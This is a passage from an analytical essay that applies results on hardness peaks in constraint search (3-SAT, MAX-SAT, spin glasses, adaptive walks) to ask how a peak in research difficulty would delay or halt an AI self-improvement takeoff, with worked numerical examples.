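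At densities between 3.003 and the threshold, the instance has a solution but the path crosses into the unsolvable region. At a density of 3.5, this happens after the program has set only about 18 per cent of the variables. The remainder then has 3.02 conditions per unset variable, 78 per cent of them with three alternatives, and almost certainly no solution. The program can establish this only by searching the remainder completely. It then returns to the point where it crossed the boundary, changes a guess and finds a solution along another branch.

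Such a run is easy at first, then hard, then easy again. The experiments support this account, since the highest point to which the program backtracked was close to the calculated crossing point. But during the long middle stretch, the program makes no useful progress toward a solution. It spends that time establishing that an early choice was a mistake, and the search becomes easy again only once the program can undo that choice.

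A few runs cross the unsolvable region and come out on the other side without meeting a contradiction. In *Approximate analysis of search algorithms with "physical" methods*, Cocco, Monasson and colleagues ran the program many times on the same instances at a density of 3.5. With N variables, most runs took about 2^(0.035N) steps, but a share of about 2^(−0.011N) finished in linear time. For 1,000 variables, a typical run would take about 34 billion steps, while one run in 2,000 would need at most about 1,000. Abandoning each run after 1,000 steps and starting again should therefore succeed after about two million steps, although the number of restarts still grows exponentially with the size of the instance. The quick runs avoid contradictions by chance from the start, so they are not evidence that a search gets easier the longer it continues.

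Above the threshold, a problem almost never has a solution, so the search almost always ends in a proof that none exists. For 1,000 variables, Cocco and Monasson's measurements imply that the search takes about 2^89 steps at a density of 4.3, 2^32 at 10 and 2^15, or tens of thousands, at 20. At high densities the exponent is close to 0.292N/d, where N is the number of variables and d is the density. At a density of 10, a typical branch ends in a contradiction after the program has set about 9 per cent of the variables.

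The rule for choosing variables determines whether and where the crossing happens. Cocco and colleagues also studied vertex cover, where the task is to mark a limited number of nodes in a network so that every link touches a marked one. In random networks with two links per node on average, a cover exists if the program may mark more than 39 per cent of the nodes. A program that considers nodes in random order is fast only if it may mark more than 57 per cent, and it takes exponential time between 39 and 57 per cent. A better rule is to find a node with a single link and mark its neighbour. A program using this rule finds a cover in linear time throughout the solvable range, provided nodes average fewer than 2.72 links.

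### The constrainedness knife-edge

In *The Constrainedness Knife-Edge* (1998), Walsh asked a similar question about problems at the threshold. For each density, he generated 1,000 random 3-SAT instances and followed a Davis–Putnam program down its first branch. At each depth, he estimated kappa, the measure of constrainedness based on the expected number of solutions.

Setting variables changes kappa in two opposite ways. The number of conditions per variable falls, which makes the remaining problem looser. But the conditions also get shorter, which makes them stricter, since a condition with two alternatives rules out a quarter of the combinations and one with three rules out an eighth. In Walsh's experiments, the first effect was larger at densities below 4.3 and the second was larger above it, so loose problems got looser and tight ones got tighter. At 4.3 the two effects roughly cancelled,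 and kappa hardly changed until deep in the search.

A short argument suggests why. Setting a variable cannot add solutions, so the expected number of solutions never exceeds its starting value, 2^(N(1−κ₀)), where κ₀ is the starting value of kappa. After i settings, N − i variables remain. Putting both facts into the definition of kappa gives

κ after i settings ≥ (N × κ₀ − i) / (N − i)

With 100 variables and 50 of them set, a starting value of 0.6 gives a bound of 0.2, a starting value of 1 gives 1, and a starting value of 1.4 gives 1.8. A value of 1 is therefore a balance point, and any difference from it grows as the search continues. (For 3-SAT the match is only qualitative. Kappa equals 1 at a density of 5.19, whereas the balance in the experiments was at 4.3.)

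Walsh thought the knife-edge partly explains why threshold problems are hard. Each guess leaves a smaller problem that is no more obviously solvable or unsolvable than the one before, so the program has to search deep before it can tell whether its guesses were right. If this is right, the hardest problems do not get easier until the search is most of the way to a solution.

In *Is there a Constrainedness Knife-edge?* (2000), John Slaney disputed the explanation. According to his abstract (in Slaney, Thiébaux and Walsh's *Search and Phase Transitions*), the effect is real but does not always coincide with the threshold, depends more on the algorithm than on the problem, and does not help to explain why threshold problems are so hard.

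The formulas behind the table above support at least part of this. At a starting density of 2.8, they give a kappa of 0.54 at the start, 0.57 after a quarter of the variables are set and 0.50 after half. These instances are easy even though kappa is nearly constant for half of the run, so a flat kappa is not a sign that a problem is hard. Slaney's objection looks sound to me only in that limited sense, because it leaves open whether the flatness adds to the difficulty at the threshold.

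Walsh also tested whether leaving the knife-edge quickly shortens the search. On solvable 100-variable instances at a density of 4.3, the median search took 1,174 nodes when the program always chose the value that leaves the lowest kappa, and 3,903 under a standard rule. On unsolvable 50-variable instances, the opposite choice worked best, with a median of 2,575 nodes when the program raised kappa and 7,419 when it lowered it. The best choice therefore depends on whether a solution exists, which the search is meant to determine.

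A program can at least estimate how much of a search remains. Slaney and colleagues describe a method, published with Philip Kilby in 2006, that assumes the unexplored part of a search tree resembles the explored part. They report reliable estimates for decision and optimization problems. The method works because backtracking is systematic and never needs to search the same part of the tree twice.

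### Plateaus in local search

Cocco and colleagues describe the simplest version of local search, which picks a broken condition at random and flips a random one of its three variables. A random starting assignment breaks one condition in eight. At a density of 2, the number of broken conditions falls quickly to zero. At a density of 3, it also falls quickly at first, but then fluctuates around a fixed level for a very long time. In simulations, this plateau first appears at a density of about 2.7, far below the threshold and below the density at which solutions are thought to split into clusters.

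A rough calculation shows where the plateau comes from. Let φ be the share of conditions that are broken. A flip repairs the chosen condition. The flipped variable also appears in about 3d others, and the flip repairs all of those that are broken. Of those that hold, it breaks about one in seven, because a condition can hold in seven ways and in only one of them does it depend on that variable alone. Repairs and breakages balance when

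1 + 3dφ = 3d(1 − φ)/7

which gives φ = ⅛ × (1 − 7/(3d)). The level is above zero only if d exceeds 7/3, or 2.33, so the estimate is somewhat off but has the right form. At a density of 3 it puts the plateau at 2.8 per cent, or about 42 broken conditions out of 1,500.

Early gains come easily because the search starts from a bad assignment, where many conditions are broken and almost any flip helps. Near the plateau, each flip breaks about as many conditions as it repairs, so the program reaches a solution only when a rare run of lucky flips brings the number of broken conditions to zero. The wait for such a run grows exponentially with the number of variables.

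Waiting times on the plateau roughly follow an exponential distribution, which is memoryless, so a run that has already spent a million flips there has about the same expected remaining wait as a run that has just arrived. The end is quick, but nothing beforehand shows that it is close. Singer and colleagues cite the same kind of distribution for WSAT, their more selective program, and conclude that restarting it is hardly worthwhile. Parkes (2002), in *Easy Predictions for the Easy-Hard-Easy Transition*, also found that a program of this family behaves as if it had a separate threshold, below the one where solutions disappear.

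The number of broken conditions is also a poor measure of progress. Cocco and colleagues give an example from XORSAT with 15 variables and seven conditions, of which only the central one is broken. Each of its three variables also appears in two of the outer conditions. Flipping one of the three repairs the central condition but breaks two outer ones, while flipping any other variable breaks one more condition and repairs none. A program that never accepts a flip that increases the number of broken conditions therefore cannot solve the instance from this state, although three flips together would. Large random XORSAT instances almost always contain such traps, but fewer than two per billion variables, so experiments of ordinary size would not reveal them.

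### From any solution to the best one

All of these programs stop at the first solution. AI developers usually want a better system than the one they have, and may never consider the job finished. The corresponding constraint problem is maximum satisfiability, or MAX-SAT, where the goal is to find the assignment that breaks the fewest conditions.

Changing the task from satisfying every clause to satisfying as many as possible can remove the easy region at high densities. Zhang (2001), in *Phase transitions and backbones of 3-SAT and maximum 3-SAT*, contrasts the easy-hard-easy pattern of 3-SAT with an easy-hard pattern in MAX-SAT. *Effective optimization using sample persistence* (2017) also describes a change from easy to hard at the critical point. Below that point, many assignments satisfy every clause, and local search finds one easily.

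The difference comes from when a program can abandon a branch. In ordinary 3-SAT, it can do so after one broken condition. With 100 variables and 1,000 conditions, a density of 10, counting expected assignments, as for the threshold, suggests that even the best assignment breaks about two dozen conditions. A MAX-SAT program therefore cannot abandon a branch until that branch has broken about that many, which happens much deeper in the search. Zhang also studied a version that accepts any assignment that breaks at most a constant number of conditions. This restores early pruning, and the pattern again resembled that of 3-SAT.

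Zhang found that the backbone of MAX-SAT, the set of variables with the same value in every optimal assignment, grows from nothing at low clause densities to almost all the variables at high ones. It includes half of them at roughly the density where half of the 3-SAT instances are solvable, and it does not shrink above that density.

Slaney and Walsh (2002) point out that many optimization programs work by solving a series of decision problems. In the example with 1,000 conditions, such a program checks whether some assignment breaks at most b of them. At b = 125 it quickly finds one, because a random assignment breaks about that many. The search gets harder as b falls towards two dozen. Once the program reaches the optimum, it must prove that the next lower value is impossible, which is also hard. The problem would be easy again far below the optimum, since b = 0 can quickly be ruled out,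 but a program that lowers b step by step never gets there.

This series of questions is closer to self-improvement than anything on the usual hardness curve, because each step demands a better result on the same instance. Difficulty peaks at the optimum, so it rises with each improvement towards that point. In 1998, John Slaney and Sylvie Thiébaux found a general form of this relation, which expresses the difficulty of a decision problem in terms of the difficulty of the optimization problem and the distance between the target and the optimum.

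Not every optimization problem behaves like MAX-SAT. In the travelling salesman experiments of Cheeseman and colleagues, difficulty peaked between two easy regions, even though the task was to find the optimal route. Slaney and Walsh, in *Backbones in Optimization and Approximation*, found that problems with larger backbones tended to be harder in graph colouring but slightly easier in route planning. *Phase Transitions and Backbones of the Asymmetric Traveling Salesman Problem* (2011) describes research on optimization as limited compared with the many studies of decision problems.

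Nearly optimal answers can also contain information about the best one. In the travelling salesman problem, Kilby, Slaney and Walsh found that much of the backbone already appears in routes close to the optimum, so a program can use good routes to guide its search for the best. In problems like this, progress might make further progress easier. However, the gain was unreliable and running times varied widely, and the method helped less with proving that a route was the best.

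### Where efficient methods stop

If finding the best answer takes too much computation, researchers can study how close an efficient method can get. Much of the theory concerns mean-field spin glasses, which physicists devised as models of disordered magnets. "Mean-field" means that every variable interacts with all the others. In a simple model, every variable is +1 or −1 and every pair has a random weight. The score is the sum, over all pairs, of the weight times the two values, and the task is to maximize it.

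A problem with only short-range interactions is easy to solve approximately. Montanari explains that one can cut a grid into blocks and solve each separately. The only loss is from interactions across the cuts, which make up a smaller share of the total as the blocks get larger. This method does not work for a mean-field problem, which has no such blocks.

Until recently, nobody had an efficient algorithm that provably came close to the optimum in these models. Montanari describes several that now do for some of the models, although approximating the same kind of score is NP-hard in the worst case. The nearly optimal states form a tree, and the algorithms start at its root and follow a branch outwards in small steps. In other models, the tree has a long stretch without branching (a form of the overlap gap), and the algorithms stop a fixed percentage short of the optimum.

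The arithmetic is simple if the variables may take any real values whose squares add up to N. Eliran Subag's algorithm starts with every variable at zero and moves outwards, always at right angles to its current position. Let q be the sum of squares so far, as a share of N. If the random weights apply to groups of three variables, a small step dq adds √(6q) × dq to the score per variable. Adding up the steps from q = 0 to q = 1 gives

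⅔ × √6 = 1.633

The true maximum is about 1.657, so the algorithm reaches 98.5 per cent of it. No known method does better in less than exponential time, and arguments from the overlap gap show that broad families of stable algorithms cannot. With weights on pairs instead of triples, each step adds √2 × dq, and the total is 1.414, which is the true maximum.

In the three-variable model, √(6q) grows with q, so the gain per step increases until the method reaches its limit. Someone who watched only the improvements would see them getting larger and have no warning that the last 1.5 per cent takes an exponential amount of computation.

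The Unique Games Conjecture leads to a worst-case version of such a limit. A unique game is a set of conditions on pairs of variables, where each value of one variable allows exactly one value of the other. If all the conditions can hold together, the game is easy to solve, because guessing one variable's value determines the values of all variables connected to it. Subhash Khot conjectured in 2002 that it is NP-hard to distinguish games in which nearly all the conditions can hold together from games in which hardly any can. Scott Aaronson reports in *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026) that OpenAI released an AI proof of the conjecture on October 6, with a version that the proof checker Lean can verify.

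For many optimization problems, it follows that doing even slightly better than the standard approximation is NP-hard. One such problem is dividing the nodes of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. A random division gets half of the links on average. The standard method, due to Michel Goemans and David Williamson, guarantees about 87.86 per cent of the best possible number. Without the conjecture, theorists could show only that guaranteeing more than about 94.1 per cent is NP-hard. They had also shown that the conjecture would make any improvement on 87.86 per cent NP-hard, so its proof lowers the threshold to that figure. The difficulty jumps at this level of quality and does not fall again before the optimum. This result concerns the hardest networks, and an efficient method may do much better on a typical one.

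### Adaptive walks

In a much simpler model, search gets harder at a steady rate. Stuart Kauffman and Simon Levin analysed this model in *Towards a General Theory of Adaptive Walks on Rugged Landscapes* (1987), with evolution in mind. Every string of N binary digits has a random quality, independent of every other string's. A searcher tries random one-digit changes to its current string and keeps the first one that improves the quality.

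Suppose a share x of all strings is better than the current one. Each try succeeds with probability x, so the average wait is 1/x tries. The improved string is equally likely to fall anywhere among the better ones, so on average half of them are still better than it. The share falls from x to about x/2, so the next wait is about 2/x. A searcher that starts in the middle of the ranking needs about 2 tries for its first improvement, about 4, 8 and 16 for the next three, and about 1,000 for the tenth.

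"Doubling" is a slight understatement. The wait more than doubles half of the time, but sometimes the searcher lands close to the top and the wait grows enormously. Over many improvements, the typical factor is e, or about 2.72. One can check this by supposing that each try draws a new string from the whole set. The kth try is then an improvement only if it is the best of the first k, which has a probability of 1/k. The expected number of improvements in T tries, counting the first string, is therefore

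1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/T ≈ ln T + 0.58

This gives 7.5 improvements in a thousand tries and 14.4 in a million.

If every improvement multiplies the level of the technology by a constant factor g, that level grows as T^(ln g), a power law in cumulative effort T. The Jones law has the same form, with returns to research r equal to ln g. Improvements of 20 per cent give an r of 0.18, and r exceeds 1 only if each improvement multiplies the level by more than 2.72. The random ranking does not determine g, so one still needs an independent scale of capability. But the model explains how blind search can produce the steadily rising difficulty that takeoff models assume.

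The one-digit walk is also likely to stop once the share of better strings falls to around 1/N, because a string has only N neighbours. By the doubling argument, this takes about log₂ N improvements, or about ten for 1,000 digits. A searcher that can change two digits at once has about 500,000 neighbours and can usually continue, but each improvement takes many more tries.

In this model, every string within reach is equally easy to try, whereas in the apple-picking model the lowest fruit is picked first. Improvements become rare only because the current string gets better. The model's main weakness is that it assumes the qualities of neighbouring strings are unrelated. A small change to a working AI system usually leaves most of its performance intact, so good designs tend to have good neighbours, and a searcher can learn from earlier tries which changes are worth making. The waits between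 improvements can then grow much more slowly than by doubling.

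## What a peak in recalcitrance would do to a takeoff

Nothing so far establishes that AI research has a peak in recalcitrance, but we can work out how one would affect a takeoff. The effect depends on how tall the peak is, where it comes, and whether the takeoff would otherwise be speeding up or slowing down. The takeoff numbers in the examples below are illustrative.

### How long it takes to reach a level

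*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, by the philosopher Toby Ord of Oxford University, is a convenient starting point because it does not assume any particular formula for difficulty. Its basic equation is

dA/dt = f(A)

where A is the level of capability and f can be any function of it. In Bostrom's terms, f is optimization power divided by recalcitrance. A peak in recalcitrance is therefore a dip in f, unless optimization power rises enough to hide it.

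A small gain dA takes a time of dA/f(A), so the time needed to get from a starting level A₀ to a higher level A₁ is

t = ∫ dA / f(A), taken from A₀ to A₁

Suppose a system gains 10 units a month for the first 100 units, 1 unit a month for the next 10, and 10 units a month for the last 90. Gaining all 200 units takes 10 + 10 + 9 = 29 months. The 10 slow units are 5 per cent of the total but take about a third of the time.

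Ord wants to know when A would become infinite at a finite date, which he calls a singularity. He doubts that anyone in the field expects this to happen literally, but a model with a singularity may still fit a long stretch of real growth. A singularity requires two conditions:

- **Positivity condition:** f(A) is above zero at every level from the starting point upwards. Otherwise progress stops at the first level where f is zero.
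- **Blow-up condition:** the integral of 1/f from the starting level to infinity is finite.

If f(A) = A² and A starts at 1, the integral is 1, so the singularity comes after one unit of time. If f(A) = A, growth is exponential and the integral is infinite. The case f(A) = A log A lies between these: A outgrows every exponential but never reaches infinity. Starting from 2, A reaches 6.6, 168 and 1.1 million after one, two and three units of time.

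A finite peak over a limited range adds a finite amount to the integral. It can postpone a singularity but cannot prevent one.

Both conditions concern every level of capability, including those that no system has reached. Ord therefore concludes that, without strong assumptions about f, nobody can confirm or rule out an explosion from returns measured over a limited range. He would still count high returns as some evidence for an explosion. His example is a system that grows by 10 per cent one month, 20 per cent the next and 30 per cent the month after. Under the Jones law, growth that keeps accelerating through self-improvement leads to a singularity. But if the growth rate rises by ten percentage points every month, A grows roughly as e^(0.05t²), which is finite at every date.

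### Early and late peaks

Suppose a takeoff consists of 20 doublings of software. The first takes one month, and each of the others takes 0.9 times as long as the one before. Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, make a similar assumption about time horizons. In one of their scenarios each doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the last, and in another it takes 10 per cent more. With a ratio of 0.9, the whole takeoff takes

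1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9¹⁹ = (1 − 0.9²⁰) / 0.1 = 8.8 months

If recalcitrance is ten times higher during the 9th, 10th and 11th doublings, and optimization power at each level is unchanged, those three doublings take a total of 11.7 months instead of 1.17, and the whole takeoff takes 19.3 months. If the same peak comes at the 17th to 19th doublings, which would otherwise have taken a total of only half a month, the takeoff takes 13.3 months.

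| Length of each doubling relative to the last | No peak | Peak at doublings 9–11 | Peak at doublings 17–19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 8.8 months | 19.3 months | 13.3 months |
| 1.0 | 20 months | 47 months | 47 months |
| 1.1 | 57 months | 121 months | 194 months |

In the last row, where progress is slowing down even without a peak, the early peak adds 64 months and the late one adds 137. A late peak therefore causes less delay than an early one of the same height only if progress is accelerating.

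A peak delays everything after it, but each later doubling takes as long as it would have without the peak, because speed is assumed to depend only on the level reached. In the accelerating takeoff, the 12th doubling takes about ten days and the 20th about four, with or without the early peak.

The calculation treats progress as continuous, but real self-improvement is a loop in which developers train a system, use it to design a better one, and then train that. Ord calls the time each loop takes the generation time. He proves that such a process has a singularity only if generation times shrink fast enough for infinitely many generations to fit into a finite period, and the gains add up to an unlimited total. If the nth generation takes 1/n years, there is no singularity however large the gains are, but if it takes 1/n^1.01 years, there is one even if the nth gain is only 1/n.

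Ord recounts an older example by Ray Solomonoff in which AI researchers take two years to double the speed of computers. Running on the faster computers, they need one year for the next doubling, then six months, and so on, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years.

Ord thinks generation times probably have a floor in practice, because training runs and experiments take some minimum amount of time. A floor makes late peaks last longer. Suppose each doubling in the accelerating takeoff is one generation, and no generation can be shorter than a quarter of a month. The floor takes effect at the 15th doubling. Without a peak, it lengthens the takeoff only slightly, from 8.8 to 9.2 months. But if a tenfold peak means that each doubling in the peak takes ten generations, the late peak lasts 7.5 months instead of 5, and the whole takeoff takes 16. Once generation times have reached the floor,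 progress no longer accelerates, so moving the peak even later doesn't shorten the takeoff.

### What a forecaster would infer

Recalcitrance would probably rise to a real peak and fall from it gradually. Suppose it is 2, 5, 10, 5 and 2 times its normal level during the 8th to 12th doublings of the accelerating takeoff. The 7th to 10th doublings then take 0.53, 0.96, 2.15 and 3.87 months, so each takes on average 1.94 times as long as the one before. The remaining ten doublings take four months, but a forecaster who extrapolated the slowdown would expect them to take about 500 years and would conclude that the takeoff had stalled.

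The forecaster would make a similar mistake with the returns to research, r. Using Forethought's median p of 0.3, they would infer from the slowdown that r is 0.24, which is below Forethought's range, whereas r in this example is about 2 away from the peak.

After a peak, the error goes the other way, and it is worst if the underlying trend is a slowdown. If the takeoff with a ratio of 1.1 has the same sloping peak, the 10th to 13th doublings take 23.6, 13.0, 5.7 and 3.1 months, each about half as long as the last. If this continued, infinitely many further doublings would fit into the next 3.3 months, so a forecaster might well predict an intelligence explosion. But the next seven doublings take 33 months, and each takes longer than the one before.

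In both cases the measurements are accurate. The forecasts fail because they assume that a local trend will continue.

Forecasters are now extrapolating from real measurements of this kind. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used internal data to examine whether AI was speeding up the company's research. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the benchmark analysis, and falls to 1.4 times when other companies' models are included. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year.

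That may be right, but we would also see the pace double shortly before a peak in recalcitrance in an accelerating takeoff, or just after one. METR tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI assistance. This is some evidence against our being just past a peak, because it suggests that optimization power is rising rather than that recalcitrance is falling.

A peak that lies ahead is harder to rule out. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, stresses that METR observed no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. This is good evidence about the near future but weaker evidence about capability levels further off. In the example with sloping sides, the first seven doublings are identical with and without the peak.

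Ord suggests looking beyond growth rates, for example at how returns are changing and how far generation times could fall. He thinks governments might require frontier companies to report their generation times. To detect a peak in recalcitrance, forecasters would also need a record of research effort, because progress gives only the ratio of effort to difficulty.

### Why the usual formula cannot produce the far side

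Under Forethought's rule, each doubling of software takes 2^(β−p) times as long as the last, where β is the difficulty exponent and p measures how much a larger AI workforce speeds up research. Because β is positive, this ratio is above 2^(−p), which is about 0.81 when p is 0.3. The ratio approaches this limit as β approaches zero, where difficulty hardly rises and the speed-up comes from the growing workforce.

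Forethought considers values of p from 0.15 to 0.6, which give limits from 0.90 to 0.66. It also models a variant in which developers use some of their software gains to shorten training runs, so that training keeps pace with research. Progress accelerates less in this variant, and the limit for a p of 0.3 becomes 0.85.

On the far side of the peak in the slowing takeoff, the ratio is 0.51. Solving 2^(β−0.3) = 0.51 gives a β of −0.67, so each doubling of software reduces recalcitrance by 37 per cent. The model excludes a negative β, so a user can enter a low r to imitate the near side of a peak, where progress slows sharply, but not the far side.

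At best, recovery in the model is much slower than in the examples with sloping sides, where it takes three doublings. If each doubling of software takes 0.81 times as long as the one before, progress needs 11 doublings to regain its former speed after a tenfold slowdown. By then, software is about 2,000 times better.

The limit also provides a test for falling recalcitrance. Suppose AI has automated all of the research, compute is fixed, and each doubling takes half as long as the last. A growing workforce could not explain this at any value of p that Forethought considers, so improvement would have to be getting easier. If each doubling took 75% as long as the last, the evidence would be much weaker, because a p of 0.45 would explain the speed-up without any fall in recalcitrance. If humans still did part of the research, newly automated tasks could also explain a sudden speed-up.

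### Growing compute

Developers can shorten the delay by continuing to add computing power. In Forethought's equation, the speed of progress scales with compute for experiments as C^(λ(1−α)), which is C^0.3 at its median values. Compute also runs the AI researchers. If their number grows in proportion to compute, this contributes another C^0.3, so speed is proportional to C^0.6 overall. Offsetting a tenfold peak in recalcitrance then takes about 46 times as much compute, or more than 2,000 times as much if the extra compute goes only to experiments.

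In one variant of its model, Forethought assumes that compute doubles 12 times in five years, or once every five months. At that pace a 46-fold increase takes 28 months, which seems too slow to help in a takeoff that lasts about a year. But even smaller increases speed up all the work that remains. If speed grows as e^(gt), work that would take W months with fixed compute takes

T = ln(1 + gW) / g

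where g is 0.083 a month for these assumptions. Applying this formula to the earlier totals gives:

| Length of each doubling relative to the last, with fixed compute | No peak | Peak at doublings 9–11 | Peak at doublings 17–19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 6.6 months | 11.5 months | 9.0 months |
| 1.1 | 21 months | 29 months | 34 months |

The late peak in the slowing takeoff added 137 months when compute was fixed. With growing compute, it adds 13.

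Growing compute also makes the takeoff faster after a peak than it would have been without one. In the accelerating takeoff, the 20th doubling takes 2.4 days without a peak and 1.6 days with an early one, because the delay gives developers time to install more computers.

*Why early singularities are softer* (2010), a blog post about a talk by Anders Sandberg and Carl Shulman, makes a similar argument about the first human-level AI. If software holds AI back, hardware keeps improving while researchers are stuck. When they finally succeed, they can immediately run many copies of the new system, or very fast ones. In *Hardware overhang*, AI Impacts uses that term for a situation in which the hardware to run many powerful AI systems exists before the software does. Sandberg and Shulman conclude that a late takeoff would be sharper and less predictable than an early one.

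Their argument also applies to a peak in the middle of a takeoff, but only if companies keep buying computers while progress is slow. If investors mistook the slowdown before the peak for the end of the takeoff, they might stop paying for new data centres, and the delay would then be closer to the figures for fixed compute.

### When a delay becomes a halt

The peak so far has been ten times the normal level, but hardness peaks in constraint problems can be far taller because their height grows with the size of the problem. Mu and Hoos (2015), in *On the Empirical Time Complexity of Random 3-SAT at the Phase Transition*, measured this growth for several modern solvers. One of them, the backtracking solver kcnfs, took a median of 0.04 seconds on instances with 200 variables and 3,896 seconds, more than an hour, on instances with 550. Its running time grew by about 3.4 per cent with each extra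 variable, doubling every 21 variables.

Suppose a peak in recalcitrance grows in the same way. Let n be the number of design decisions that developers have to get right together. During the 9th to 11th doublings of the accelerating takeoff, recalcitrance is 1.034^n times its normal level. The last column of the table assumes that compute doubles every five months for five years and then stays constant.

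| Joint decisions, n | Height of the peak | Delay with fixed compute | Delay with growing compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 28 | 2.7 years | 11 months |
| 200 | 800 | 78 years | 3.8 years |
| 300 | 23,000 | 2,200 years | 18 years |
| 400 | 640,000 | 63,000 years | 430 years |

With fixed compute, every 100 extra decisions multiply the delay by about 28. While compute grows exponentially, every 100 extra decisions add only about three years, because the growth in compute keeps up with the exponential growth in difficulty. Once compute stops growing, extra decisions multiply the delay again. Whether a tall peak delays a takeoff or halts it in practice therefore depends largely on how long developers can keep expanding their compute.

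Even a delay of 63,000 years satisfies Ord's positivity condition, because progress continues, though very slowly. Progress stops completely only if f is zero, meaning that no amount of effort produces the next improvement. The counterpart in constraint problems is an instance with no solution.

A strict halt may be temporary if f also depends on the date. For example, a design that is impossible on today's hardware may become possible on later hardware. Ord notes that in models of this more general type, capability can even fall for a while before it grows towards a singularity.

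If more advanced systems have more interacting parts, later peaks will be taller. In the accelerating takeoff, each doubling normally takes 10 per cent less time than the last, so a late peak adds less time than an early one of the same height. That difference disappears if the peak's height grows by 11 per cent for every doubling that it is postponed. At 3.4 per cent per decision, this takes about three extra decisions per doubling. A single finite peak cannot prevent a singularity, but an endless series of peaks that grew this fast would, because each peak would add at least as much time as the one before.

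### Routes around the peak

Mu and Hoos also tested WalkSAT, a local search program in the same family as WSAT. On instances at the threshold with 1,000 variables, its median running time was 0.385 seconds. Extrapolating the results for kcnfs to that size gives several centuries. The running time of kcnfs grows exponentially even on solvable instances, so the gap isn't only due to its having to prove that some instances are unsolvable. WalkSAT's time grew roughly as the cube of the number of variables, though this may not continue far beyond the sizes they tested. If AI research is like this, a peak that nearly stops one approach might hardly slow another.

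Developers may not know which approach avoids the peak, so they may have to divide their effort. If they split it evenly among ten approaches, then under the Jones law with a λ of 0.6, each moves at 10^(−0.6), or about a quarter, of the speed it would have with everyone working on it. If one of the ten has no peak, the difficult stretch takes about four times as long as normal. If all ten have the same tenfold peak, it takes about 40 times as long. Splitting is therefore a questionable choice against a tenfold peak but a very good one against an 800-fold peak, where one easy approach would reduce the factor from 800 to about four.

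AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) mentions a route of this kind that its simulations leave out. AI projects with vast amounts of labour could get around the shortage of computing power by switching to research that relies less on experiments. One of the forecasters behind the model gives this as one reason he expects a somewhat faster takeoff than the model predicts.

Trying more approaches doesn't help if they all depend on the same slow step. *Why early singularities are softer* lists several reasons why research may have to proceed in sequence, including that important insights are rare and that researchers often need the result of one experiment before they can design the next. Sandberg and Shulman doubt that 10,000 people could achieve in one year what 1,000 could achieve in ten. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) also warns that hard-to-automate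 tasks could become a bottleneck.

Suppose one such step takes a tenth of all research time. Even if AI made everything else instant, research would be only ten times faster. If that step then became ten times harder, the whole speed-up would disappear, whichever approach the developers had chosen.

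## Whether the constraint-problem results carry over to AI self-improvement

The delays above follow from assuming that recalcitrance peaks. The constraint-problem results imply such a peak only if AI research is a search under constraints, some quantity in it acts as constraint density, progress moves that quantity through a critical value, and developers' methods slow down there. The best available test of these premises is neural network training, where physicists have measured a threshold.

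### Requirements that developers can change

The first premise is easy to defend. A new AI model has to fit in the available chips' memory, answer quickly enough, stay stable during training and do well on many kinds of task. A change that helps with one requirement often hurts another. Cunningham and Shetty also describe AI research as a search across a bumpy landscape of possible designs. They conjecture that AI agents are good at improving a design through small changes but worse at finding a better design that is very different.

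But AI developers can change the conditions of their problem, whereas those of a 3-SAT instance are fixed. A random 3-SAT problem with 1,000 variables and 4,500 conditions is a little above the threshold. Dropping 300 conditions at random lowers the density to 4.2, where most such problems have solutions. Dropping 1,000 lowers it to 3.5, where fast methods find a solution easily. *Complexity no Bar to AI*, an essay by Gwern, gives a more practical example. A warehouse robot may be worse than a person at finding its way around, but its owners can put barcode tags on the floor so that it can always locate itself.

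Developers can also add variables, but this helps only if the new variables give existing conditions more ways to hold. Adding 1,000 variables that appear in no condition lowers the density without making a problem any easier. If each condition gains a fourth alternative, it rules out one combination in sixteen rather than one in eight. The density at which the expected number of solutions falls to one then rises from 5.19 to 10.74. Enlarging a neural network is more like the second change, because the network can use the extra parameters on every training example.

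Some requirements cannot be relaxed. A forecaster predicting when AI will reach a certain level cannot count a system that reaches only a lower one, and a software intelligence explosion holds hardware fixed by definition. The premise therefore holds for requirements that come with the target, but it is much weaker for those that developers adopt for convenience, which they would presumably give up first. Even with fixed requirements, the problem may be closer to MAX-SAT, which has no easy region at high constraint densities.

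### Candidates for constraint density

For a takeoff, the most natural candidate is the performance required per unit of compute. Suppose there are 2^100 possible designs for a given amount of compute, and each doubling of the required performance leaves only one in 1,024 of the remaining designs. After k doublings, 2^(100−10k) designs are left, so kappa, the measure of constrainedness, is k/10. It reaches 1 after ten doublings, when a single design is left. A developer who tried designs at random would need about 1,000 times as many tries for each successive doubling.

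Progress pushes this quantity towards its critical value but can't push it past that value, because there are no designs to find beyond the tenth doubling. Recalcitrance rises and then becomes infinite. It could fall again if better hardware made more designs possible, but the fall would then be due to the hardware rather than to passing through a critical density.

Competition might also keep developers close to the limit. If every company demands as much from its chips as it can get, it will raise its demands with each improvement in methods or hardware, and the search will stay about as constrained as before. Research would then stay hard throughout, with no peak in difficulty.

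Compatibility requirements in a large codebase are another candidate. If the parts of an AI system have to work together in pairs, constraint density can be measured as the number of pairs per part. When every part has to be compatible with every other, 10 parts have 45 pairs, or 4.5 per part, and 100 parts have 4,950 pairs, or 49.5 per part. Density rises as the system grows, and could pass through a critical value. But if each part has to work with only four others, there are two pairs per part however large the system gets. Programmers aim for something like this when they divide code into modules.

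The limited evidence suggests that training methods, at least, constrain one another fairly loosely. Cunningham and Shetty describe an experiment in which the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy let an agent try about 700 changes to the training of a small language model. About 20 of them helped and could be combined, for an improvement of roughly 11 per cent. Muon, a training method developed in a contest using a small model, later worked in Kimi K2, which has a trillion parameters. If design decisions constrained one another tightly, improvements would seldom combine or transfer so well. However, these are successes that people chose to report, and deeper changes to a system might interact more.

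The third candidate is the amount of training data per parameter. Its advantage is that researchers have varied it in experiments and found a threshold.

### Neural network training as a test case

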